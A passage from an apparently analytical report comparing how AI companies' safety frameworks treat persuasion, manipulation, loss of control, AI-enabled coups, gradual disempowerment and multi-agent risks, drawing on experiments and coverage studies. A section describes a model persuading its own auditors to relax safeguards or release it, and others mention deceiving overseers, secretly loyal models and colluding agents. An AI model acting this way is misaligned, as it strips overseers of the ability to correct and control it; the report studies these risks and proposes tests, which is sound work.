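Overlap with other categories makes the gap smaller than it looks. A model that spread by breaking into other people's computers would need strong hacking skills, and OpenAI would probably class it as High or Critical for cybersecurity first. OpenAI accounted for this overlap by limiting the research category to replication that causes severe harm without using abilities it tracks elsewhere. The remaining gap is models that keep themselves running by legal or semi-legal means, such as earning money online and renting servers, and then do serious damage.

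The British government had a different kind of reason for taking bias and freedom of speech out of its AI institute's focus. Ministers were deciding what a public body is for, and they could do that without claiming that biased models do little harm. Bias would probably also fail OpenAI's criteria, because employers discriminated long before AI existed and courts can order a remedy, but a danger can fail those criteria and still hurt many people.

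### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the new threshold as a way to put the company's research on manipulation into practice. To reach it, a model must be able to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, over the course of their interactions with it, consistently and substantially enough to cause additional harm at "severe scale".

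Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse, so someone has to be using the model to cause harm. The category would probably exclude a chatbot that made its users dependent on it without anyone intending this. It might also exclude mass-produced AI-written posts on social media, because the people reading them never interact with the model. OpenAI's 2023 definition covered both conversations and fixed content, so Google's is narrower in this respect.

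Google has promised to measure its models' ability to manipulate people. In *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, a company representative told Axios that Google had developed new tests for manipulation, including studies with human participants. If a model reached the threshold, Google could not release it until an internal body had reviewed a structured argument that the risk was acceptable. OpenAI gave up that kind of review for persuasion when it removed the category.

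Like OpenAI, Google expects slow harm that society could defend itself against, but it treats this only as a reason for less strict security. Under OpenAI's criteria, slow, repairable harm is a reason to exclude a danger altogether. Google also sets no death toll or dollar figure for "severe scale", so it can count damage to an election without estimating deaths or financial losses.

European rules may have influenced Google as well. Goldman and Kahn reported that when OpenAI dropped persuasion, some members of the European Parliament were complaining that a draft of the EU code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code, published that July, made harmful manipulation one of four risks that companies must always identify, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

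Google's framework followed two months later. In it, Google promised to review whether the framework was suitable for managing "systemic risk", the EU's term. The announcement also described misaligned models that interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" their operations, the same three verbs as in the code's description of loss of control. This is only circumstantial evidence that the code influenced the framework, and Google DeepMind had been testing for manipulation since 2023. The code may have led Google to turn existing research into a formal threshold.

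The category has changed little since. In its April 2026 revision, Google left the threshold's wording unchanged and still called it exploratory. It raised the recommended security for manipulation, weapons and cyberattack to better protect models against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but it did not give manipulation one of its new lower thresholds. A model that could manipulate people on a smaller but still troubling scale would therefore not reach any threshold in this category.

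### OpenAI names manipulation again

OpenAI brought the danger back on May 28, 2026, in its Frontier Governance Framework. The document serves as both the framework that California's law requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. The European Commission's power to enforce the EU rules was due to begin on August 2, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

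OpenAI now defines harmful manipulation as a risk arising from the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. It had much the same concerns in 2023, when it thought a model rated High might dramatically affect elections.

OpenAI now treats manipulation much more lightly than it used to. For its other three categories, it estimates how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Its approach to manipulation, which it calls "exploratory", is still in its early stages and has no tiers, and OpenAI prefers to monitor for manipulation after release.

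OpenAI has a point about monitoring, because an influence operation is a pattern of activity across many accounts, which a laboratory test of one model won't reveal. But a company can both monitor its users and set a threshold, as Google does. OpenAI also can't use monitoring to find out before a launch whether a new model is far more manipulative than the last one.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and this nominally covers manipulation. But the public document includes no tiers or risk estimate for manipulation, so readers can't tell when the risk would become unacceptable. The full version that OpenAI prepared for the EU may be more specific, since the public document is only a summary for EU purposes.

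Manipulation is not the only demoted danger to reappear. The table shows how OpenAI has classified four dangers since 2023.

| Danger | December 2023 framework | April 2025 framework | May 2026 legal document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked, with four levels | Removed | Named as harmful manipulation, without tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, as part of CBRN | Research category | Named as part of CBRN, but the upper tiers don't describe them |
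| Self-replication | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Research category | Partly covered by loss of control, in exploratory tiers |
| Automated AI research | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Tracked category | Part of loss of control |

### One document for priorities, another for the law

OpenAI now keeps two lists. It uses the Preparedness Framework to set its own priorities, including those that go beyond the law, and the newer document to show regulators how it meets their requirements. The lists can differ because the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently from the law and doesn't depend on the law's computing-power thresholds.

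Anthropic adopted the same arrangement earlier. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, becoming the first major AI company to explain in detail how it would comply with California's law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's announcement, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), listed cyberattack, CBRN weapons, and AI sabotage and loss of control. It did not mention manipulation, perhaps because the law doesn't cover it.

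By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) was describing the same compliance framework as also covering harmful manipulation, but its voluntary policy still had no threshold for manipulation. Anthropic's two documents differ more than OpenAI's in one respect, because Anthropic's voluntary thresholds also leave out cyberattack, which OpenAI tracks in both of its documents. Anthropic says its compliance framework uses a tiered system to evaluate models against the risks it covers.

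Anthropic has also proposed four categories for governments to use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research. The list includes cyberattack, for which Anthropic has no voluntary threshold, but omits manipulation. Anthropic apparently accepts a legal duty to cover manipulation but does not count it among the dangers that would justify letting governments block deployments.

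Google follows the pattern less closely, because its main framework includes manipulation and sets a threshold for it. The other two companies that wrote the first frameworks now name manipulation only in a document written for regulators.

Companies have sensible reasons to keep two documents. Laws define their terms differently, and a company that tried to satisfy all of them in one framework might lose sight of the risks it considers worst. Anthropic describes its voluntary policy as its view of best practice, even where that differs from what the law requires.

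A legal list is also harder to shorten than a company's own. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 simply by revising its own policy. It can't drop manipulation while it follows the EU code, which requires every signatory to assess that risk. Anthropic made a similar argument for California's law, which it expects to stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments as models improve or competition grows.

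But the company still decides most of what goes under each heading. OpenAI has to assess manipulation, yet its public documents don't list any manipulation test result that would make it delay a model.

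## Does the evidence on AI persuasion justify leaving it out?

The evidence only partly justifies leaving persuasion out. In experiments, AI models now change people's minds better than champion debaters do. Researchers who look for the same effect in elections and influence operations find very little, mainly because few people will sit through the conversation. That supports OpenAI's decision to have no release threshold for mass political persuasion, although most of the evidence came after the company had decided. The evidence doesn't support also leaving persuasion out of the research categories, and it has little bearing on an AI system that persuades the people who oversee it, since they read its arguments as part of their jobs.

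### What happens when people agree to talk

In a typical experiment, a participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chats with a model that researchers have told to argue for one side, and then rates the statement again. A control group has no such conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how persuasive 19 models were on 707 political issues. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for real candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders.

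| Experiments | Participants | Immediate effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | 76,977 in Britain | 9 to 12 points for the leading models | For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | More than 2,300 | 2 to 3 points | About a third of the effect after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against humans | 6,923, of whom 2,782 took part in the political follow-up | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 points for AI, 0.4 for humans, after 5 to 10 months |

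The American effect looks small, but *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) estimates that ordinary political advertising shifts the vote by less than one percentage point. It also reports that the effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. People probably hold firmer views about Donald Trump than about psychedelics, so experiments on less familiar policies may exaggerate what a model could do in a presidential race.

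The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite human debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back and practised against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers slowed the models to about the debaters' own pace, roughly 50 words every minute and a half, the models did no better than the debaters who had practised.

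The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a slowed one made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The 2025 experiments had found a similar pattern. Telling one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information made it more persuasive but cut its share of accurate claims to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. Tailoring the argument to the individual increased persuasion by less than half a point.

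Those experiments also raise a practical doubt about thresholds for frontier models. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, when a second model picked the most persuasive of a dozen candidate replies. A propagandist could therefore get much of this ability without using a frontier company's models.

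On the persuasion scale that OpenAI dropped, a model that beats world-champion debaters has clearly passed Medium, the level of ordinary human writing and conversation. If OpenAI had kept the category, it would now have to decide whether such a model was High, and so too persuasive to release without stronger safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in an October 2023 post that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes the post.

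### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, which demands more of a participant than changing a rating on a screen. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

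The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, too few to detect any but a strong one. Fact-based argument was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. A company that tested only for changed opinions could therefore miss a model that was very good at getting sympathisers to act.

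One experiment in the contest with human experts measured donations. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years and an AI model each asked people to donate from a £1 bonus. The model raised nearly 15 pence more per person. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect from either the model or the canvassers.

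Google DeepMind's researchers study manipulation, which they define as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance through false urgency. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants read cards that favoured one option. Others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal and, in one version, was told to manipulate them.

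When told to manipulate, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies about public policy, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. Yet it was often no more successful with the instructions, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief. The model outperformed the cards most clearly on investments and did worst on health, where the cards were more effective in one comparison. Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries.

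This makes Google's threshold for harmful manipulation hard to apply. Counting manipulative tactics won't show whether they work, and success with investors in one country is poor evidence about patients in another. The stakes were also a few dollars at most, because no ethics board would let researchers do serious harm to participants. A company can use such experiments to measure a model's ability to manipulate people, but it has to infer what would happen at "severe scale".

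### What a real campaign would need

These researchers all paid participants for their attention. A campaign has to win the attention of people who would rather be doing something else, reach them often enough that the effect doesn't fade, and get them to act, all while opponents argue back. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the easy part.

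The 2026 evidence suggests that the biggest problem for would-be persuaders is reaching people. Some American campaigns used chatbots to text with voters before the November midterms. Tadepalli, drawing on CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), reports that one campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. At that rate, texting a million people would bring 17,000 replies. Even if one in ten of the people who replied changed their vote, which is a generous assumption, the campaign would gain 1,700 votes, or 0.17% of the people it texted.

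AI persuasion could still be worth paying for. Simon cites an estimate that it costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would interest campaign managers, but it wouldn't make AI a new kind of political weapon.

A chatbot that people already use has their attention. Shortly before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were asking chatbots about the election and that some chatbots recommended candidates. Whoever controls a popular chatbot could tilt its answers without users knowing.

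Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared stealth persuasion with open persuasion by assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

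This is the best evidence that the paid experiments overstate the danger to elections, as Kalla concludes. But it covers only one policy, and another chatbot could raise the subject without being asked. An effect of one point could also matter in a close race if a company applied it to tens of millions of users.

### Plenty of material, little measured effect

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli points out that Republicans still lost badly, and that polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. If AI had produced a late swing, it should have favoured Republicans, who bought most of the advertisements.

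That argument rules out little more than an enormous effect. Polls that miss by four points can't detect a one-point effect, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. More importantly, the midterm spending mostly went on advertisements rather than conversations with AI, and in the 2025 experiments, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

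Covert influence operations have also had little effect for the amount of material they produce. OpenAI's first public report on them described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Tadepalli adds that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But that report covers older models, and companies can only report the operations they catch. Hackenburg and colleagues note that covert operations now reportedly use AI for two-way conversations as well. A conversational operation that worked well might be the least likely to appear in a company's report.

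People can also resist AI persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was partisan, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little instruction gave some protection. Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to help. In an election, both parties can use the same models, and a voter who hears from one side will usually hear from the other.

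### Persuasion against OpenAI's five criteria

Persuasion clearly meets OpenAI's "net new" criterion, which uses 2021 as its baseline. A debating system that researchers described that year could not match professional debaters. Models now beat professional debaters, and each conversation costs almost nothing.

Persuasion is also arguably measurable. Researchers have run randomised experiments on it with tens of thousands of people. Conversations with paid participants are an imperfect guide to what would happen in an election, but OpenAI's question-and-answer tests for biology are also an imperfect guide to what would happen in an attack. The persuasion experiments are slow, however. The expert study aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders, which is a lot to repeat before every launch.

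AI persuasion could plausibly cause severe harm, though not mainly through elections. During a pandemic, someone could use a model to talk large numbers of people out of a vaccine. Someone could also try to start a bank run, which would be consistent with the finding that manipulation works best on investment decisions. No experiment has come close to testing either. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the petition experiments, name vaccination as a higher-stakes behaviour that still needs study.

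A stolen election doesn't count as "severe" harm under OpenAI's definition, but it might under Google's. The experiments can't settle which definition is right. They suggest that a modest shift across a whole electorate is a more realistic worry than a model that can convince almost anyone of anything, which was OpenAI's old Critical level.

Whether persuasion meets the last criterion, that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, depends on what counts as the harm. If the harm is the changed opinion, the evidence favours OpenAI, since most of the effect wears off within months and corrections can reverse it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase.

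The fading of AI's persuasive effects is less reassuring if the harm comes from what people do while persuaded. A vote still counts after the voter has second thoughts, and a campaign can time its conversations for the final week before an election. Corrections also help only if someone notices the falsehood.

Under OpenAI's wording, political persuasion meets three of the criteria and fails two, which is enough to keep it off the tracked list. But the vaccine and bank-run cases are serious enough for a research category, which is meant for uncertainties like the large gap between paid experiments and real campaigns.

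### When the audience is the developer

A model that tried to get its restrictions reduced, or to get its developer to release it despite a worrying test result, would need to convince only a few engineers and managers, not millions of voters. These people already spend their days reading what it writes, and they may ask it to analyse its own test results or draft the case that it is safe. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could influence "the judgments of the humans tasked with auditing them".

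Most of the reasons for calm about elections don't apply here. The model has its audience's attention, can make its case repeatedly, and might face no opponent unless the company appoints one. It hardly matters whether the persuasive effect fades, because a decision to release a model or relax a safeguard can be made in one meeting and be hard to undo. The harm could be as severe as anything the model can do without the safeguard, so this kind of persuasion could meet the two criteria that political persuasion doesn't.

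It is much less clear how likely this is to work, because none of the experiments above tested whether a model could persuade its own auditors. Auditors are better informed than the average participant, can check claims against logs, and are expected to be suspicious. But knowledge seems to help only a little. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. A model that persuades by producing claims faster than people can check them is also well suited to a long technical argument with a tired reviewer.

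The companies' lists cover this danger mostly under loss of control, where it doesn't fit very well. OpenAI and Anthropic look for models that deceive their overseers or tamper with safety evidence, but a model could argue openly for its own release, using true but selective facts. That model might fit neither of two Google categories, because nobody would be misusing it and it wouldn't need stealth.

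Developers could test for this fairly directly by giving experienced reviewers the records of a model with a planted fault, having a model argue that the system is safe to release, and comparing how many sign off with a group that sees only the records. They could then repeat the test with the model held to short, slow replies, since those limits removed its advantage over the debaters. Reviewers who knew they were in an experiment would probably be more careful than usual, so finding no effect would be only mildly reassuring, but an increase in sign-offs would be hard to dismiss.

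## Which risks are on nobody's list?

Persuasion appears on a few lists, but some other dangers appear on no company's list. Researchers have described how a small group could use AI to seize power, how people could slowly lose influence over their own societies, and how AI systems themselves might be harmed. No company has a threshold for any of these, and no public institution appears to be responsible for preventing them. Companies also leave out emotional dependence on chatbots, failures among interacting AI agents, and banks failing together because they use the same model. Some government laboratory, regulator or court is at least partly addressing each of these last three dangers.

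### How to look for a gap

Finding what the lists leave out takes a much longer list. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks. Most of them fit into 24 kinds of risk, from unfair discrimination to harm to AI systems. Four questions then show who covers each kind:

1. Has an AI company set a threshold for it?
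2. Has a government body published tests or research on it?
3. Does a law name it and require someone to deal with it?
4. Does another public body, such as a central bank or a privacy regulator, already have the job under a more general mandate?

No list includes harm to AI systems, while every list includes biological weapons. Most other risks are on some lists but not others.

The answers also distinguish risks that researchers write about from risks that an institution must act on. Researchers can publish many papers on a danger without obliging anyone to delay a model, inspect a company or warn the public. Government research falls between the two, because a public institution does the work but nobody has to act on the results.

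The catalogue leaves out any risk that nobody has written down yet, and it gives little coverage to newer ones. According to the newsletter writer akesha, in *1,725 Ways AI Could Go Wrong*, only 7% of the frameworks used to build the catalogue include risks from interacting AI agents, and 3% include the welfare of AI systems.

### What the coverage studies found

Several studies partly answer this question for laws, company frameworks or tests. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) checked 684 proposed and enacted American federal documents against the catalogue's 24 kinds of risk. It counted a risk as having good coverage if a document described specific measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more. The table shows some of the counts.

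| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Concentrated power and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 1 |
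| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Risks from interacting AI agents | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

A risk with a low count gets little attention in documents about AI, but people may still be protected from it. The archive that Hung and colleagues used leaves out most general laws, so environmental harm looks neglected even though ordinary pollution law applies to a data centre's generators. One good statute can also protect people more than fifty bills that never pass. These explanations are less convincing when the count is zero.

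Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, coded the documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* page covers a wider set of about 1,000 documents from the same archive. It warns that the model tends to mark a risk as covered when a document merely uses the language of governance. If so, the low counts may still be too high. The five least-covered risks in the wider set are AI welfare, interacting agents, devaluation of human effort, concentrated power and environmental harm. This isn't independent confirmation, because most of those documents are also US federal documents.

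*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) compared a more international set of 21 documents, including the EU's AI Act and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It scored each document from 0 to 3 on 29 risks, where 0 meant no mention and 3 meant specific provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Economic and systemic risks had the lowest average, at 0.30, and alignment and control had the highest, at 1.04.

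These averages exaggerate the problem. If one strong law dealt with a risk and the other twenty documents sensibly left it out, the risk would score 3 ÷ 21, or about 0.14. Some of the scoring is also debatable. Franklin lists the monitoring of deceptive models among the risks with almost no coverage, although Google has a threshold for models that could evade oversight. But the differences between risks within a single company's framework don't depend on averaging across documents. Anthropic's framework scored 2.3 on alignment and control but 0.3 on economic and systemic risks, and Google DeepMind's scored 2.3 and 0.0.

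*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of twelve companies monitored two to four areas of risk, and that most did not explain why they excluded others. Cohere explained some of its exclusions. It left out autonomy, self-replication, and radiological and nuclear risks because it considered the research on them too new, often without clear threat models or developed methods. Nearly every risk in the rest of this section could be excluded for the same reason.

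In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU code tells companies to consider. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. But the six benchmarks were mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and did not include specialised tests such as RepliBench. A company clearly can't satisfy the code by running popular benchmarks, but the study doesn't show that nobody tests for loss of control.

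Safety tests have a narrower version of the same problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers 210 of them and reports that most test for predetermined types of risk, using predetermined triggers.

### A small group that uses AI to seize power

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or warn someone. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing these people's work. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

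"AI-Enabled Coups" gives three reasons why AI would make a coup easier. Leaders could replace staff, who have consciences and divided loyalties, with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could train a model to be secretly loyal to them while serving everyone else normally until they needed it. And a few people could have sole access to systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons development, leaving everyone else without comparable systems to resist them.

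*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a power grab might begin inside a company. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to a new model before anyone outside has seen it. Without effective oversight, they start to use it for their own ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a military route, in which whoever controls an automated army no longer has to worry about mutiny. That could be a foreign enemy, the company that built the army, or a government trying to stay in office.

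*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also describes how one country could become dominant through economic growth, without a coup. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, one a year ahead of the other. If output doubles every year, the leader always has twice as much as the follower. But if growth accelerates, so that output grows twofold in the first year, fourfold in the second and eightfold in the third, the leader's output goes from 2 times the follower's to 4 times to 8 times. Growth would have to keep accelerating for a long time to make one country dominant, which is a strong assumption.

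Company frameworks handle these scenarios badly because they are mostly designed for malicious outsiders or models that escape human control. In these scenarios, the model obeys a person who may have the authority to switch off the safeguards. Even if the company has tested the relevant abilities, such as hacking, it hasn't asked what its own leaders could do with them.

Anthropic covers more of this danger than most. It justifies its threshold for automated research partly by the possibility of "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". It recommends that any developer that reaches the threshold make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". The developer would also have to make the case that nobody had deliberately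 trained the models to have dangerous goals, which would cover at least some secret loyalties.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, however, not commitments. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and for training that departs from the published principles for its models. That could expose a plot, but the logs have to reach someone the plotters don't control. Anthropic also plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its reports on this work, which would help if the expert saw enough of the underlying material. The phrase about the global balance of power also fits rivalry between countries better than a takeover within one country.

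*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) fairly objects to treating all concentrated power as a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The coup scenario meets this requirement better than a general complaint about large technology companies, because it identifies the people whose refusal normally stops a coup and explains how AI could replace them. It is less convincing about timing, because a company that attempted a coup too early would still need electricity, chips and many cooperative people.

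Many experts take the broader danger of concentrated power seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. On average, the experts put the chance of concentrated power causing a catastrophe by late 2030 at 18% without new safeguards. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, and the margins of error overlap heavily. Yet Hung and colleagues counted 48 federal documents that covered weapons and cyberattacks well, and only one that covered concentrated power well.

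The 18% covers more than the chance of a coup. The category also includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and losses of more than $100 billion could count as a catastrophe. The experts' answers are useful here mainly for comparing risks. They saw concentrated power as about as dangerous as the risks at the top of the companies' lists. They also gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for nearly all the risks in the survey.

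No institution appears to have a duty to check whom a company's most capable models obey. Courts and parliaments are responsible for stopping coups in general, but by the time a coup is visible enough for a prosecutor to act, it may be too late. Franklin doubts that companies will fill the gap, since no company will write binding rules about its own market concentration. Anthropic's recommendation about chief executives is a partial counterexample, though it is not yet binding.

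### Influence that people lose gradually

Most people could lose power without anyone seizing it, which Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment. They argue that states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives people leverage even when nobody consults them. If AI does more of the work, that leverage shrinks.

Each step can look sensible. A company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so. A government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so it has less reason to keep workers happy, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens. People might keep the right to vote while the economy, the news and the administration increasingly run without them. All of this could happen without a misbehaving model or an attacker.

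Kasirzadeh describes a related danger, the accumulation of many smaller harms. A society might survive scams, job losses, surveillance and distrust individually, but together they could weaken it so much that one more shock would make it collapse. A threshold set for one model and one kind of harm would miss this, because each contribution falls below it.

Several bodies watch parts of the problem. Labour ministries count jobs, and Britain's AI Security Institute studies overreliance. The International AI Safety Report covers labour markets and human autonomy, but it makes no specific policy recommendations and leaves broader concerns to other efforts, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. That panel assesses evidence and has no power to hold back a model's release.

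The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats effects on employment and education as risks that accumulate slowly, and recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment. It also assessed how prepared 24 countries were for AI risks in general, and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Better reporting would do little about a gradual loss of influence, though, because such a loss may never produce an incident.

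Nobody has the job of putting together the signs of harm that different agencies see. Franklin notes that job losses and declining human skills can be measured, but that responding to them would require labour ministries, education systems and welfare programmes to coordinate. A labour ministry might see that fewer people work, and an election regulator that fewer people vote, without either having reason to connect the two.

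The case for gradual disempowerment still rests much more on argument than on measurement. During industrialisation, many workers gained political power even as machines took over their old jobs. Voters could also tax AI companies and share out the money while they still have the leverage. The theory would be easier to assess if its supporters agreed on what they expect to see in the next five years, such as a government growing less responsive to voters as its revenue from wage taxes falls.

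### Failures that no single model causes

Companies mostly test one model at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) argues that groups of interacting agents bring new risks. The agents might fail to coordinate even when they share a goal, work against each other when their goals conflict, or collude when people want them to compete. For example, shopping sites might each use an AI agent to set prices, and the agents might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Each agent could still pass its own safety test, because testing an agent alone can't reveal collusion.

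*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* attributes the neglect of multi-agent risks partly to how few multi-agent systems existed in early 2025, and partly to the many problems researchers still had with single agents. The first reason is getting weaker as companies deploy more agents.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts nine tests, out of 40, that mainly concern safety among multiple agents, and six that mainly concern autonomy and control. By that count, researchers have built more tests for multi-agent risks, which are missing from the companies' lists, than for autonomy and control, which is on the short list. The number of tests is weak evidence of their quality, but a lack of tests can't be the whole reason companies leave multi-agent risks out.

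Some public bodies cover part of the risk from interacting AI agents. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for collusion. Prandi and colleagues list collusion, poor coordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies in the EU code. Signatories therefore have to consider these tendencies when they assess a named risk such as loss of control, but they don't have to treat interacting agents as a risk category. National Technical Committee 260, which wrote China's framework, describes a physical version of the risk, in which one faulty robot, vehicle or drone sets off a chain of failures across a fleet.

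Models can also fail together without interacting. Suppose ten banks each use a different model to manage their trading, and each model has a 1% chance of making a disastrous mistake on a given day. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten happen on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 1 in 100 billion billion. If all ten banks use the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, the chance is 1%. Real banks would fall between these extremes because they use different data and have human traders, but the AI companies' thresholds don't measure where.

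The same could happen to electricity companies that all rely on one model to forecast demand. AI companies' cyber categories cover an attacker who breaks the grid, but not an accident in which every electricity company gets the same bad forecast.

Finance is also where expert concern and official attention differ most. Hung and colleagues report that the experts' median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 kinds of risk. Among the federal documents that address any broad area of AI risk, fewer than 30% mention the sector. Even among documents about fraud and scams, only 20% do.

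That gap is probably smaller than it looks. Central banks and financial supervisors have a duty to keep the financial system stable whatever the cause of a crisis, and the archive excludes most of the general laws they use. But in the 21 AI documents, Franklin found almost nothing on macroprudential rules, which protect the financial system as a whole instead of individual banks. A supervisor can ask a bank which model it uses, but may not know how the model works or whether it will change next week. The AI company knows more, but its framework doesn't require it to look for this problem.

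### Emotional dependence and mental health

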